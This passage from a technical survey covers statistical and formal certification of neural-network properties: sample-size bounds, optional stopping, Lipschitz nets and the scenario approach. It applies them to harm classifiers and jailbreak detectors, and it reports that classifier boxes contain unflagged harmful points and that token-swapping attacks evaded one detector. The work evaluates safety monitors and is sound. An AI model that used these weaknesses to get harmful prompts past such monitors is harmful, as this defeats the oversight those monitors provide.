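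Wald's two limits are approximations. In an example that Legay and Delahaye take from Younes, the targets for the two kinds of error were 20% and 10%, but the limits guaranteed only that the rates would be at most 22.2% and 12.5%. In 10,000 simulated tests, the rates were 17.5% and 8.2%, below the targets.

If $v_0$ is zero, one failure is enough to reject the region, and Wald's test becomes the zero-failure test. Legay and Delahaye note that a fixed-size test is already optimal in this case.

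### Three sample sizes for the same tolerance

Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, present a toolbox that estimates how often a neural network's output stays inside a chosen set. It offers two methods, and for $\varepsilon = \beta = 0.001$ they need very different numbers of samples:

| Method | Formula for $N$ | Samples | What they establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKW inequality | $\ln(2/\beta)\,/\,2\varepsilon^2$ | 3,800,452 | The share of points below every possible score, to within 0.1 percentage points |
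| SAVER's scenario bound | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{e}{e-1}\big(\ln(1/\beta)+1\big)$ | 12,510 | A threshold that at most 0.1% of points exceed |
| Zero-failure bound | $\ln(1/\beta)\,/\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$ | 6,905 | $V \le 0.1\%$ if no sample fails, or the same kind of threshold from the worst score |

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers the whole distribution of scores at once. Researchers can choose any pass mark after seeing the finished curve and read off $V$ with a known error, whether or not there were failures. Because the formula contains $\varepsilon^2$, halving the error takes four times as many samples.

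The DKW inequality is a poor way to certify that failures are rare. With an error of 0.1 percentage points, it supports $V \le 0.1\%$ only if none of the 3,800,452 samples fails. In that case, the zero-failure bound would show that $V$ is below two in a million.

SAVER's scenario method moves the edge of the set until every sample is inside, which makes the highest sampled score the new threshold. The 1997 result covers this case, so 6,905 samples are enough. The scenario formula requires 12,510 because it also covers problems with several parameters fitted to the samples, and it isn't tight when there is only one.

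The methods can also give very different answers. In one of SAVER's examples, the inputs to a small network came from a very heavy-tailed distribution, and the toolbox searched for a circle containing 99.9% of the outputs. The DKW method gave a radius of about 767, while the scenario method gave about 16,200 because its circle had to include the most extreme sample. But the DKW circle is guaranteed to contain only 99.8% of outputs, since the curve may be off by 0.1 percentage points.

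When each sample is slow, the number of samples needed determines what is practical. SAVER also tested a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and 381 simulator runs took two hours. At that speed, 6,905 runs would take a day and a half, and 3,800,452 would take more than two years.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

All these bounds except Wald's test assume that researchers decide on $N$ before they start. Suppose they want to certify $V \le 1\%$, hit a failure, and start again with 299 new samples. If the true $V$ is just above 1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing no failures. After 14 attempts, they are more likely than not to have a run without failures to report.

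Keeping the existing samples and drawing more is safer but still breaks the guarantee. Suppose researchers check after 299 draws and certify the region if there are no failures. Otherwise, they keep drawing and certify it if there is at most one failure at 473 draws, two at 628, or three at 773. Each check alone has an error rate just under 5%, but for a region with $V$ just above 1%, the probability of a wrong certificate is about 7.6% after two checks and 10.7% after four.

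In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that for common confidence intervals, including Clopper-Pearson, and for some true probabilities, anyone who keeps checking as samples accumulate is certain to reach a sample size at which the interval excludes the true probability. They found that most earlier work on their problem had used such intervals while checking repeatedly, which invalidated its correctness proofs. Budde and colleagues surveyed software for statistical model checking and found that, of ten tools that estimate a probability to a precision chosen by the user, only two used a sound method by default.

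One repair is to divide $\beta$ among the looks. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities (the union bound). Alamo and colleagues apply this to designs that researchers revise after each failed test. They allow the $k$th attempt an error probability of $6\beta/(\pi^2k^2)$, so the total is never more than $\beta$, however many attempts there are. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the first attempt needs 348 samples without a failure, the second 486 and the tenth 806, and each attempt needs new samples.

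A search that accepts only designs with no failures in their samples can fail even when an acceptable design exists. In an example from Alamo and colleagues, the tolerated violation probability is 10% and the best possible design has a violation probability of 7.4%, yet such a search has a more than 98% chance of certifying no design in a million attempts. They recommend allowing more failures, with correspondingly more samples, as the attempts go on.

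The other repair is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals which, with probability at least $1-\beta$, all contain the true value at once. Kueffner and colleagues build theirs from a running comparison. In the simplest version, after $n$ draws with $d$ failures, each candidate value $q$ for the violation probability gets the number

$$M_n(q) = \frac{\int_0^1 u^d(1-u)^{n-d}\,du}{q^d(1-q)^{n-d}}.$$

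The denominator is the probability of the observed sequence if $V = q$, and the numerator is its average probability over all possible values of $V$. If $q$ is the true value, $M_n(q)$ has an expected value of 1 at every step. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of $M_n(q)$ ever reaching $1/\beta$ is at most $\beta$. Researchers can therefore permanently discard $q$ as soon as $M_n(q)$ reaches $1/\beta$, and they can stop sampling whenever they like.

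For a run without failures, the formula becomes $M_n(q) = 1/\big((n+1)(1-q)^n\big)$. With $\beta = 0.05$, 984 draws without a failure rule out every failure probability $q$ of 1% or more. This is over three times the 299 draws in the fixed plan, but the test can still succeed after an early failure, since 1,262 draws with one failure are also enough. Across their benchmarks, Kueffner and colleagues' method needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method.

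Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, offer a way to convert any fixed-sample test into an anytime-valid one. At each step, they assume the null hypothesis is true and calculate the probability, given the data so far, that the test will reject it at the full sample size. They stop once this probability passes a threshold.

Wald's test assumes that both hypotheses were fixed before sampling began, so it can't justify early stopping in every case. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses it to decide when a language model has produced its leading answer often enough to stop sampling. This rule works well in practice, but Wald's guarantee doesn't apply to it. The paper therefore proposes a replacement that collects evidence for each answer separately. The replacement's measured error rate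 stayed below the stated level.

### Testing many layers and reporting those that pass

Reporting only the regions that pass undermines the guarantee, as repeated looks do. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a region at each layer, all with $V$ just above 1%. A team tests each region with its own 299 samples and reports the layers with no failures. At least one layer has about an 80% chance of passing, so the team will probably publish a certificate, and any certificate it publishes will be false.

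The union bound fixes this with a modest increase in samples. If each layer gets an error budget of $\beta/32$, it needs 643 clean samples, and the probability of any false certificate is at most 5%. The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so 1,000 regions would need just 986 clean samples each. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses the same division to get Clopper-Pearson intervals that hold for many groups of data at once. The bound doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the same samples can be used to test several candidate regions.

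Researchers may test several cone dimensions, steering strengths or pass marks as well as several layers, and each combination counts as a separate test. If they use sampled scores to pick the best of 20 candidate cones, they can apply the union bound and take 597 samples for each cone. Or they can pick a cone by any method and test it once on 299 fresh samples, which needs no correction. Readers can make the correction themselves only if the researchers report how many regions they tested, including those that failed.

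## When can finitely many checks settle every point?

Passing samples can prove that the property holds throughout the region only if we know enough about the score to rule out failures between them. If we know the score is linear or convex, checking a few well-chosen points is enough. If we know only how steep it can be, we have to test points close enough together, and in high dimensions that usually takes too many points.

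### When the worst point has to be a corner

A function is convex if, between any two points, it never rises above the straight line joining its values there. On a bounded polytope, such as a box, a convex score reaches its maximum at a corner. Every point $h$ of the polytope is a weighted average of the corners $v_1, \dots, v_m$, with non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, so convexity gives

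$$s(h) = s\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i v_i\Big) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, s(v_i) \le \max_i s(v_i).$$

If every corner passes, so does every other point, but this doesn't hold for a dome-shaped score. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, the score $0.5 - h^2$ is −0.5 at both ends but 0.5 in the middle, so both ends can pass while the middle fails.

A box in 4,096 dimensions has $2^{4096}$ corners, far too many to check. But if the score is linear, each coordinate contributes separately, so we can pick the worst value for each one. For example, the score $s(h) = 1 - 2h_1 + h_2$ on the box $2 \le h_1 \le 5$, $0 \le h_2 \le 1$ is highest when $h_1$ is as small as possible and $h_2$ is as large as possible, at $(2, 1)$. The score there is −2, so the whole box passes after one evaluation.

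If effects were linear, checking a concept cone's basis vectors would also settle the whole cone. In the earlier toy model, where a direction's effect depends only on its cosine with a single refusal direction, if all five basis vectors work, every mixture of them must work too. In a real model, many non-linear layers come after the intervention, so a mixture of two working directions can fail.

### One worst-case point for a harm classifier

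Kezins and colleagues applied the corner argument to classifiers that flag harmful prompts. In each one, a language model turns the prompt into an activation $h$, and a small final layer (the head) turns $h$ into a probability of harm:

$$p(h) = \sigma(z), \qquad z = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier flags the prompt if $p(h)$ is above a threshold $\tau$, so the score is $s(h) = \tau - p(h)$. This score isn't convex, but $\sigma$ always increases, so the worst point is still the one with the lowest $z$. For a box in which coordinate $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, Kezins and colleagues compute that value directly:

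$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b.$$

The claim holds at every point in the box exactly when $\sigma(z_{\min}) > \tau$. The boxes were rotated to fit the data, but rotating the weights in the same way leaves $z$ unchanged, so the calculation stays exact.

Random sampling would have practically no chance of finding this point. If all 4,096 coordinates have ranges of the same width and weights of the same size, $z_{\min}$ lies about 111 standard deviations below the average $z$ of uniform draws from the box.

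The team trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes around the activations of 10,000 harmful prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. For each classifier they tried both a single box around all the activations and a set of smaller boxes around clusters of them. They used two thresholds, one that balanced missed harm against false alarms and one low enough to catch every harmful prompt in a test set of 100. For Llama the two thresholds were the same. In every configuration, the boxes contained at least one point that the classifier would let through, so none received a certificate.

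For the single boxes, running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts was enough to refute the universal claim without the formula. Each box contains all the activations used to build it, and some of those failed. The lowest-scoring harmful prompt got 0.070 from the BERT classifier, 0.002 from GPT-2's and 0.003 from Llama's, all below even the lower thresholds. The formula may add something for the clustered boxes, because the clustering method can leave outliers out.

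The lower threshold is the lowest score in a sample of 100 prompts. This supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most about 3% of similar prompts score below it. It is therefore unsurprising that the threshold caught all 100 test prompts but missed some of the 10,000.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful activations. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so they could calculate the share of the mixture that each classifier flags without drawing samples. These shares give measure claims in which $\mu$ is the fitted mixture. For the balanced thresholds, the violation probability $V$ is 45% for BERT, 10% for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama.

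| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Harmful test prompts flagged | Share of fitted mixture flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 80% |

The last two columns should roughly agree if the mixture describes harmful prompts well, but they don't for BERT and Llama. If the Llama classifier missed 20% of prompts like these, it would have had about a two in ten billion chance of catching all 100, so the mixture is more likely to be wrong. Calculating $V$ exactly doesn't correct errors in $\mu$. For Llama, the team had too few activations to estimate how thousands of coordinates vary together, so they treated the coordinates as uncorrelated within each component. BERT flags 100% of its mixture at its lower threshold of 0.13, even though at least one of the prompts used to fit that mixture scored 0.070.

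The method verifies only the head, not the language model that determines whether a newly worded harmful prompt produces an activation inside the box. The corner argument doesn't carry over to an earlier layer, because the score is not a linear, or even convex, function of the activation there. Other verification tools can bound a score through non-linear layers, but Kezins and colleagues note that the errors accumulate with depth until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

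### When the score can't change quickly

Suppose that the score has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so that for any two points in the region

$$|s(h) - s(h')| \le L\,\lVert h - h' \rVert.$$

Suppose also that the tested points form a net of spacing $r$, meaning that every point of the region is within distance $r$ of a tested one. If every tested point has a margin greater than $Lr$, the universal claim is true. To prove it, take any point $h$ and let $h_i$ be the nearest tested point. The score can rise by at most $Lr$ on the way from $h_i$ to $h$, so

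$$s(h) \le s(h_i) + Lr < 0.$$

With $L = 2$ and a spacing of 0.1, for example, every tested point needs a margin above 0.2.

The property holds throughout a ball around each point that passes the test, with radius equal to the margin at that point divided by $L$. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove this for image classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where the margin is the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's. A net of tested points establishes the property over the whole region if these balls together cover it.

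The difficulty is finding an $L$ that is both correct and small enough to be useful. For a differentiable score on a convex region, $L$ is the greatest length of the gradient in that region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives rules for calculating an upper limit on $L$ from a network's parts. Constants multiply when one function feeds into another and add when two functions are added. The logistic function has a constant of 1/4, so a harm classifier's head has a constant of at most a quarter of the length of $w$.

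The problem is much worse for deep models because the bounds on their layers' Lipschitz constants multiply. A layer that adds its output to the residual stream has a constant of at most one plus the constant of its update. If each update has a constant of 1, the bound doubles at every layer and reaches about 4.3 billion after 32 layers. The true constant may be far smaller, but we can't use a smaller value without proving that it is also an upper bound.

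Even the true Lipschitz constant can be unhelpful, because it depends on the steepest spot in the region. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make it arbitrarily large when the function is almost flat everywhere else, and proposes an average measure of smoothness for learning problems. But an average can't support a claim about every point, because the property may fail at the steep spot.

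Some scores, such as the attack success rate that Wollschläger and colleagues used, have no Lipschitz constant. They generated answers by always taking the most probable next token, so a tiny change of direction can switch one token and, through it, the rest of the answer. The rate therefore moves in jumps. A net over a refusal cone would need a continuous score instead, such as the model's probability of beginning with a refusal.

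### How many points a net needs

Comparing volumes gives a lower bound on the size of a net. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius $r$ has $r^d$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. The balls of radius $r$ around the tested points have to cover the whole unit ball, so the net needs at least $(1/r)^d$ points. For a spacing of one half in 4,096 dimensions, that is $2^{4096}$ points, a number with 1,234 digits.

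A cone with few basis vectors needs far fewer checks. The directions in a five-dimensional cone cover 1/32 of the unit sphere in five-dimensional space, and the directions within 5 degrees of a given one cover about 1/92,000 of it. A 5-degree net over the cone therefore needs at least about 2,900 directions, close to the 2,995 clean samples that certify $V \le 0.1\%$ at 95% confidence. The real number is somewhat higher because the patches around tested directions overlap and extend past the cone's edges. A 1-degree net would need at least 1.8 million directions.

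By the same calculation, the 256 directions that Wollschläger and colleagues drew from each cone could not form a net with spacing below about 9 degrees in five dimensions, even if perfectly placed. With that placement, they would prove the claim for every direction in the cone only if each tested direction passed by more than the score could change over 9 degrees.

### Using random draws instead

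Random points can also form a net, but it takes more of them because they leave gaps. For example, a square with sides of length 1 can be divided into 100 equal cells. Once every cell contains a sample, every point is within a cell's diagonal, about 0.141, of a sample. The probability that $N$ uniform draws all miss a particular cell is $0.99^N$, so the probability that any cell stays empty is at most $100 \times 0.99^N$. This bound falls below 5% with 757 draws, whereas a regular grid guarantees the same maximum distance with 25 points. In general, filling $M$ equally likely cells with probability at least $1-\beta$ takes about $M \ln(M/\beta)$ draws, and in high dimensions even $M$ draws are too many to be practical.

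Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, use random samples to form a different kind of net, an ε-net, which has a point in every set of a chosen family that has probability at least $\varepsilon$. If the family consists of balls of radius $r$, and each ball centred in the region has probability at least $\varepsilon$, the ε-net is also a net of spacing $r$. Blohm and colleagues instead reduce each image to two numbers, the classifier's confidence in its prediction and the distance to the nearest change of class. Each set in their family contains the images with at least a certain confidence and less than a certain distance. The required sample size then depends on how simple this family is and not on the dimension of the images.

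For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the method needs 989,534 images. If one confidence level and one distance had been fixed in advance, about 53,000 images without a failure would have been enough at the same error probability. The extra images provide guarantees for many pairs of confidence level and distance, so a pair can be chosen after sampling. The result is still a measure claim, because in the main setting up to 1% of the predictions above a given confidence may have a class change closer than the certified distance.

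In 211 of 230 runs, the guarantees held on separate test images at every confidence level they covered. Blohm and colleagues suspect most of the 19 exceptions arose because their samples, validation images with added noise, differed from the test images. They also prove how much the guarantee weakens when the distributions differ. In their main setting, if the two distributions disagree by half a percentage point on the probability of some event, the bound rises from 1% to more than 100%.

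### From a small V to the worst case

Smoothness also connects the measure claim to the worst point in the region. A smooth score can't have a tall, isolated spike, so a serious violation has to be surrounded by smaller ones, and these add to $V$. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, turn this into a bound. Suppose that every ball of radius $r$ centred in the region has probability at least $g(r)$ under $\mu$, where $g$ is strictly increasing. If $V \le \varepsilon$, then

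$$\max_{h \in R} s(h) \le L\, g^{-1}(\varepsilon).$$

To see why, suppose the worst score is $\delta > 0$, reached at some point. Moving away from that point lowers the score by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the property fails everywhere within $\delta/L$ of it. This ball has probability at least $g(\delta/L)$. Since $V$ is at most $\varepsilon$, we get $g(\delta/L) \le \varepsilon$, and solving for $\delta$ gives the bound.

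In the unit square with uniform sampling, a ball overlaps the square least when it is centred at a corner, where only a quarter of it lies inside, so $g(r) = \pi r^2/4$. With $L = 1$ and $V \le 0.1\%$, no score in the square can exceed 0.036.

This limits how bad a violation can be but doesn't rule violations out. To rule them out, we can require a margin of at least $m$ at every sample. If the property fails at some point, then every point within $m/L$ of it has a margin below $m$, and each random draw has probability at least $g(m/L)$ of landing there. In the same square, if 2,995 draws all have margins of at least 0.036, we can accept the universal claim at 95% confidence. This takes fewer draws than making a random net with the same spacing, because the samples only have to hit the neighbourhood of one violation, not every neighbourhood in the square.

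In the five-dimensional cone, random samples are least likely to land near the basis vectors, because 15/16 of the directions within 5 degrees of a basis vector lie outside the cone. Establishing with 95% confidence that the property holds in every direction in the cone would take about 138,000 random directions, each passing by at least the most the score can change over 5 degrees. That is a lot of text to generate and judge, but it is possible.

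Finitely many samples cannot settle every point in thousands of dimensions, because $g(r)$ shrinks like $r^d$. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues observe that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and regard this as inherent to the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) finds the same dependence for uniform samples from a box. Even when $L$ is known, the chance that one draw reveals a violation of a given height is a fixed fraction raised to the power $d$. If the fraction is one half, the chance is about one in a thousand in 10 dimensions and about one in $10^{30}$ in 100 dimensions.

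The bound is useful when the uncertainty has few dimensions. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues designed a detector for cyber intrusions into a power grid. The detector has to ignore ordinary changes in demand, which they described with a single parameter between 0 and 1. With 22,618 samples, they could say at 99% confidence that no change in this family would push the detector's reading more than 0.0005 above the highest sampled value. They derived $L$ from a model of the grid, but nobody has an equally simple model of what happens to an activation inside a language model.

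### Estimating the Lipschitz constant only moves the problem

If we can't calculate $L$, we can't replace it with the steepest slope measured at many random points and still have a proof. $L$ is the maximum gradient length over the whole region, and the gradient could be longer at a point we didn't sample. Finitely many gradients therefore can't prove an upper bound on $L$, for the same reason that finitely many scores alone can't prove that the property holds everywhere.

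Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that for simulations with noisy outputs, the data can give a lower confidence bound on $L$ but not an upper one while some points remain unsampled, since the function may be steeper there. Keslin proves that the lower bound converges to the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. The bound is therefore a reasonable estimate, but a certificate requires a value that is not too low at the sample size we have. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) states that estimating the constant from random evaluations gets harder as the dimension grows, regardless of the function.

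The best-known attempt is the CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues introduced for image classifiers. They sample random points in a ball around an image, compute the gradient of the margin at each, and record the longest gradient in each batch. They then fit these batch maxima with a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The distribution they fit has a finite upper end, which they use as $L$. Dividing the image's margin by $L$ gives an estimate of how far the image can move before its class changes. This method allows for gradients longer than any in the sample, and it works on networks too large for formal verification.

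Ian Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample. It rounds the inputs of an ordinary, fragile network to the nearest of 255 levels. The network behaves almost as before, but its output is now flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random points land on the flat parts, where the gradient is zero, so the network gets the same CLEVER score as a constant function and is rated extremely robust.

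A true staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so the theory doesn't cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with steep ramps. If the ramps take up a millionth of each step in one dimension, their slope is a million times that of the unrounded function. A sample of 20,000 points still has a 98% chance of missing every ramp, and if it does, no statistical fit to the sample can recover the ramps' slope.

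Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is meant for people who can see inside the network. They compute gradients as if the rounding step's output were equal to its input. In their test on a large image classifier, the average score for the closest rival class was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust. Both values were below 0.206, the average distance at which an attack had succeeded.

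This works for the staircase because the analyst knows it is there and what to replace it with. It doesn't help with steep parts that nobody knows about, so Goodfellow's general objection still applies. A score below the attack's distance may also not be a valid limit, since a better attack might succeed at a distance shorter than the score.

The objection may matter more for activations than for images. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* found sharp boundaries much like the ramps in Goodfellow's staircase, and gradients sampled at random points would come mostly from the flat parts between them.

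### Building the smoothness in

Developers can design or train a network to have a known limit on its Lipschitz constant, instead of measuring the smoothness of a finished network. Luo and colleagues review several ways to do this, including the use of weight matrices that preserve lengths and so have a constant of 1. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a stack of these layers has a constant of at most 1 at any depth, provided the activation functions' constants are also at most 1.

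Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applies a similar idea to small classifiers that read a prompt one token at a time. The classifier keeps a state $x_t$, which it updates with each new token embedding $u_t$:

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t.$$

Suppose that an attacker can change every coordinate of every embedding by up to $\rho$. Let $\lVert A \rVert$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$, and define $\lVert B \rVert$ in the same way. At each step, the possible error in the state is multiplied by at most $\lVert A \rVert$ and then grows by at most $\rho \lVert B \rVert$. If $\lVert A \rVert < 1$, the update is a contraction, and the error can never exceed

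$$\frac{\rho\,\lVert B \rVert}{1 - \lVert A \rVert}.$$

An input is certified if its final score is further from the decision boundary than the error can move it. The certificate covers every perturbation within the limit and requires no sampling. Thapliyal encouraged contraction by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever $\lVert A \rVert$ rose above 1.

The test used a toy classifier for toxic comments, with eight numbers in its state and up to 64 tokens of input. The penalty lowered $\lVert A \rVert$ from 1.091 to 0.999, and accuracy did not suffer. The share of correctly classified comments with a certificate rose at every perturbation size:

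| Largest change per coordinate | Certified without the penalty | Certified with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 41.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.0005 | 9.7% | 36.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 25.7% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 12.7% |

Thapliyal compared these perturbations with the distances between word embeddings and found that a perturbation of 0.0001 is much smaller than the change caused by a typical typo.

Having $\lVert A \rVert < 1$ is sufficient for certification but not necessary, although Thapliyal presents $\lVert A \rVert = 1$ as the exact line between classifiers that can be certified and those that can't. A matrix with rows $(0.5, 0.6)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ has $\lVert A \rVert = 1.1$, yet repeated multiplication by it shrinks every error to zero. For the toy classifier, with $\lVert A \rVert = 0.999$, the bound on the error after 64 tokens is only about 6% of its long-run limit. The penalty helped mainly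 because it made errors grow much less over a short text.

The toy classifier can be certified without contraction. Its final score is linear in all the embedding coordinates and the allowed perturbations form a box, so the worst case is a single corner that we can calculate exactly, as Kezins and colleagues did. Contraction can still make the worst case less severe, and it would matter more for a non-linear network, where no such formula exists.

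Thapliyal also trained a larger, two-layer classifier to detect jailbreaks, but the proof doesn't cover it. It caught every attack in the main benchmark when the attacks were fixed in advance. When an attacker with access to its weights could swap tokens, all 30 plainly worded harmful prompts in the test got past it. A logistic regression on the average token embedding matched or beat it at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The regression is linear before its final logistic step, so the corner formula gives it an exact guarantee, although Thapliyal argues that it can't have a formal one.

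## What changes when the region is fitted to the samples?

The zero-failure bound assumes that researchers choose the region before they draw the samples. If they instead fit a box around $N$ activations, all $N$ lie inside it, whatever its violation probability $V$. Even a box fitted around ten activations would have zero failures on those ten, although in thousands of dimensions it would miss almost every new activation.

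For a fitted region, a sample counts as a violation if it lies outside the region, so $V$ is the probability that a new draw from $\mu$ lands outside. A small $V$ shows that the region covers most activations drawn from $\mu$, but not that a harm classifier flags everything inside it, which has to be checked separately.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, which comes from control engineering, corrects for the fitting. Suppose that a design consists of $d$ adjustable numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and has a cost $c^\top x$. For each point $h$, only some designs are acceptable, and these form a set $X_h$. The robust program is to find the cheapest design that is acceptable for every possible point:

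$$\min_x\; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to } x \in X_h \text{ for all } h.$$

For a box, $x$ lists the lower and upper limits on each axis, the cost is the sum of the widths, and $X_h$ contains every box with $h$ inside it. The robust program usually has infinitely many constraints. The scenario program keeps only the constraints from $N$ independent draws:

$$\min_x\; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to } x \in X_{h_1}, \dots, x \in X_{h_N}.$$

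Its solution $x^*$ is the smallest box around the samples. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove that

$$\Pr\big(V(x^*) > \varepsilon\big) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With $d = 1$, only the first term remains, and the right side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the zero-failure bound. A threshold is a single fitted number, which is why the worst sampled score could serve as one without requiring more samples.

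For larger $d$, the right side is the sum that the Clopper-Pearson method uses for a fixed region with $d-1$ failures. Fitting $d$ numbers therefore weakens the guarantee as much as $d-1$ failures would in a test of a fixed region, even though every sample lies inside the fitted region.

| Fitted region | Variables | Samples for $V \le 1\%$ at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1 | 299 |
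| Disk in the plane | 3 | 628 |
| Box in 768 dimensions | 1,536 | About 160,000 |
| Box in 4,096 dimensions | 8,192 | About 834,000 |

Campi and Garatti give the example of a strip in the plane, described by its slope, height and width. The narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points also contains at least 99% of the distribution, with a confidence of about 99.999%. An earlier bound guaranteed only a confidence of at least −47.4, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative.

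The theorem holds for any $\mu$, known or unknown, but it requires independent draws and closed, convex sets $X_h$. If several solutions tie, a fixed rule must choose among them. The basic version also assumes that every sampled program has a solution. Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, objects that this assumption excludes important cases, such as linear programs with Gaussian uncertainty, and proves bounds without it. The objection doesn't affect boxes, because there is always a smallest box around a finite set of activations.

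### Why the number of variables matters

A support sample is one whose removal would change the solution. For a box, the support samples are the ones that determine where its sides are. If a convex program with $d$ variables has a solution, it has at most $d$ support samples, however many samples there are.

The proof starts with problems that always have exactly $d$ support samples. Among $m$ samples, every set of $d$ is equally likely to be the support set, and there are $\binom{m}{d}$ such sets. The first $d$ samples are the support set exactly when the other $m-d$ satisfy the solution fitted to those $d$ alone. If that solution has violation probability $v$, this happens with probability $(1-v)^{m-d}$. Let $F$ be the distribution of $v$. Some set must be the support set, so the probabilities add up to 1:

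$$\binom{m}{d} \int_0^1 (1-v)^{m-d}\, dF(v) = 1 \quad \text{for every } m \ge d.$$

Only $F(v) = v^d$ satisfies all of these equations. Setting $m = N$ and integrating over the values of $v$ above $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) = \binom{N}{d} \int_\varepsilon^1 (1-v)^{N-d}\, d\,v^{d-1}\, dv,$$

which equals the sum in the theorem. So for these problems the theorem is exact, and no better bound is possible. Campi and Garatti then show that for convex problems with fewer support samples the same sum is still an upper limit.

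### A box around harmful activations

We can compare the theory with a measurement by Kezins and colleagues, who used 9,900 activations to build boxes around harmful activations and then checked how many of another 100 fell inside. The prediction below is our calculation and doesn't appear in their paper.

Add one new activation to the $N$ old ones, and draw the smallest box around all $N+1$. The new activation lies outside the old box only if it is a support sample of the bigger one. A box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ sides, so it has at most $2n$ support samples, and each of the $N+1$ activations is equally likely to be the new one. The expected share of new activations outside the box is therefore at most

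$$\frac{2n}{N+1}.$$

| Classifier | Dimensions | Upper limit on expected share outside | Measured share outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 15.5% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 82.7% | 77% |

The GPT-2 result is slightly over the limit, but with only 100 held-out activations, random variation of about four percentage points is normal.

Kezins and colleagues don't give the size of their GPT-2 model. An account called entfane, the same name as the account that hosts the paper's code, has a model called *gpt2_constitutional_classifier_with_value_head*. Its 498 MB weight file is consistent with the smallest GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters at four bytes each and, according to Hugging Face, 768 dimensions. This classifier may not be the one in the paper. If they used the next size up, which has 1,024 dimensions, the limit would be 20.7%, which is also compatible with 17%.

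The close match is partly luck, because $2n/(N+1)$ is only an upper bound. If a new activation had an independent 1 in 9,901 chance of falling beyond each side, the expected shares outside would be 14% and 56%. Outliers that are extreme on many axes at once would lower these shares, since one sample would then set the position of many sides.

However, Kezins and colleagues rotated each box to the main axes of the same activations it was built to enclose. Along some of those axes, these particular activations happen to spread little, which probably makes new activations more likely to fall outside the box.

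Strictly, fitting the axes also invalidates the calculation. Removing almost any activation turns the axes slightly and changes the box, so nearly every activation is a support sample and the theorem gives no useful limit. Researchers could restore the guarantee by fitting the axes to half of the activations and the box to the other half. The limit for GPT-2 would then rise to 31%, but the theorem would give no limit for Llama, because the box has 8,192 sides and only 4,950 activations would remain to fit them.

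A box fitted to a compact, round cloud of activations would miss most new points if the cloud had thousands of dimensions and there were only a few samples per dimension. Llama's poor coverage is therefore not good evidence for Kezins and colleagues' explanation, which is that the model spreads its representations of harm over a vast region, though that may be true.

### Counting support samples afterwards

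The theorem allows for $d$ support samples, but the actual number may be much smaller. Wait-and-judge bounds use the actual number, which researchers count after solving the program. For $k$ support samples, let $\varepsilon(k)$ be the value of $v$ between 0 and 1 that solves

$$\binom{N}{k}(1-v)^{N-k} = \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{m=k}^{N-1} \binom{m}{k}(1-v)^{m-k}.$$

If $s$ is the number that the researchers count, then $\Pr\big(V > \varepsilon(s)\big) \le \beta$.

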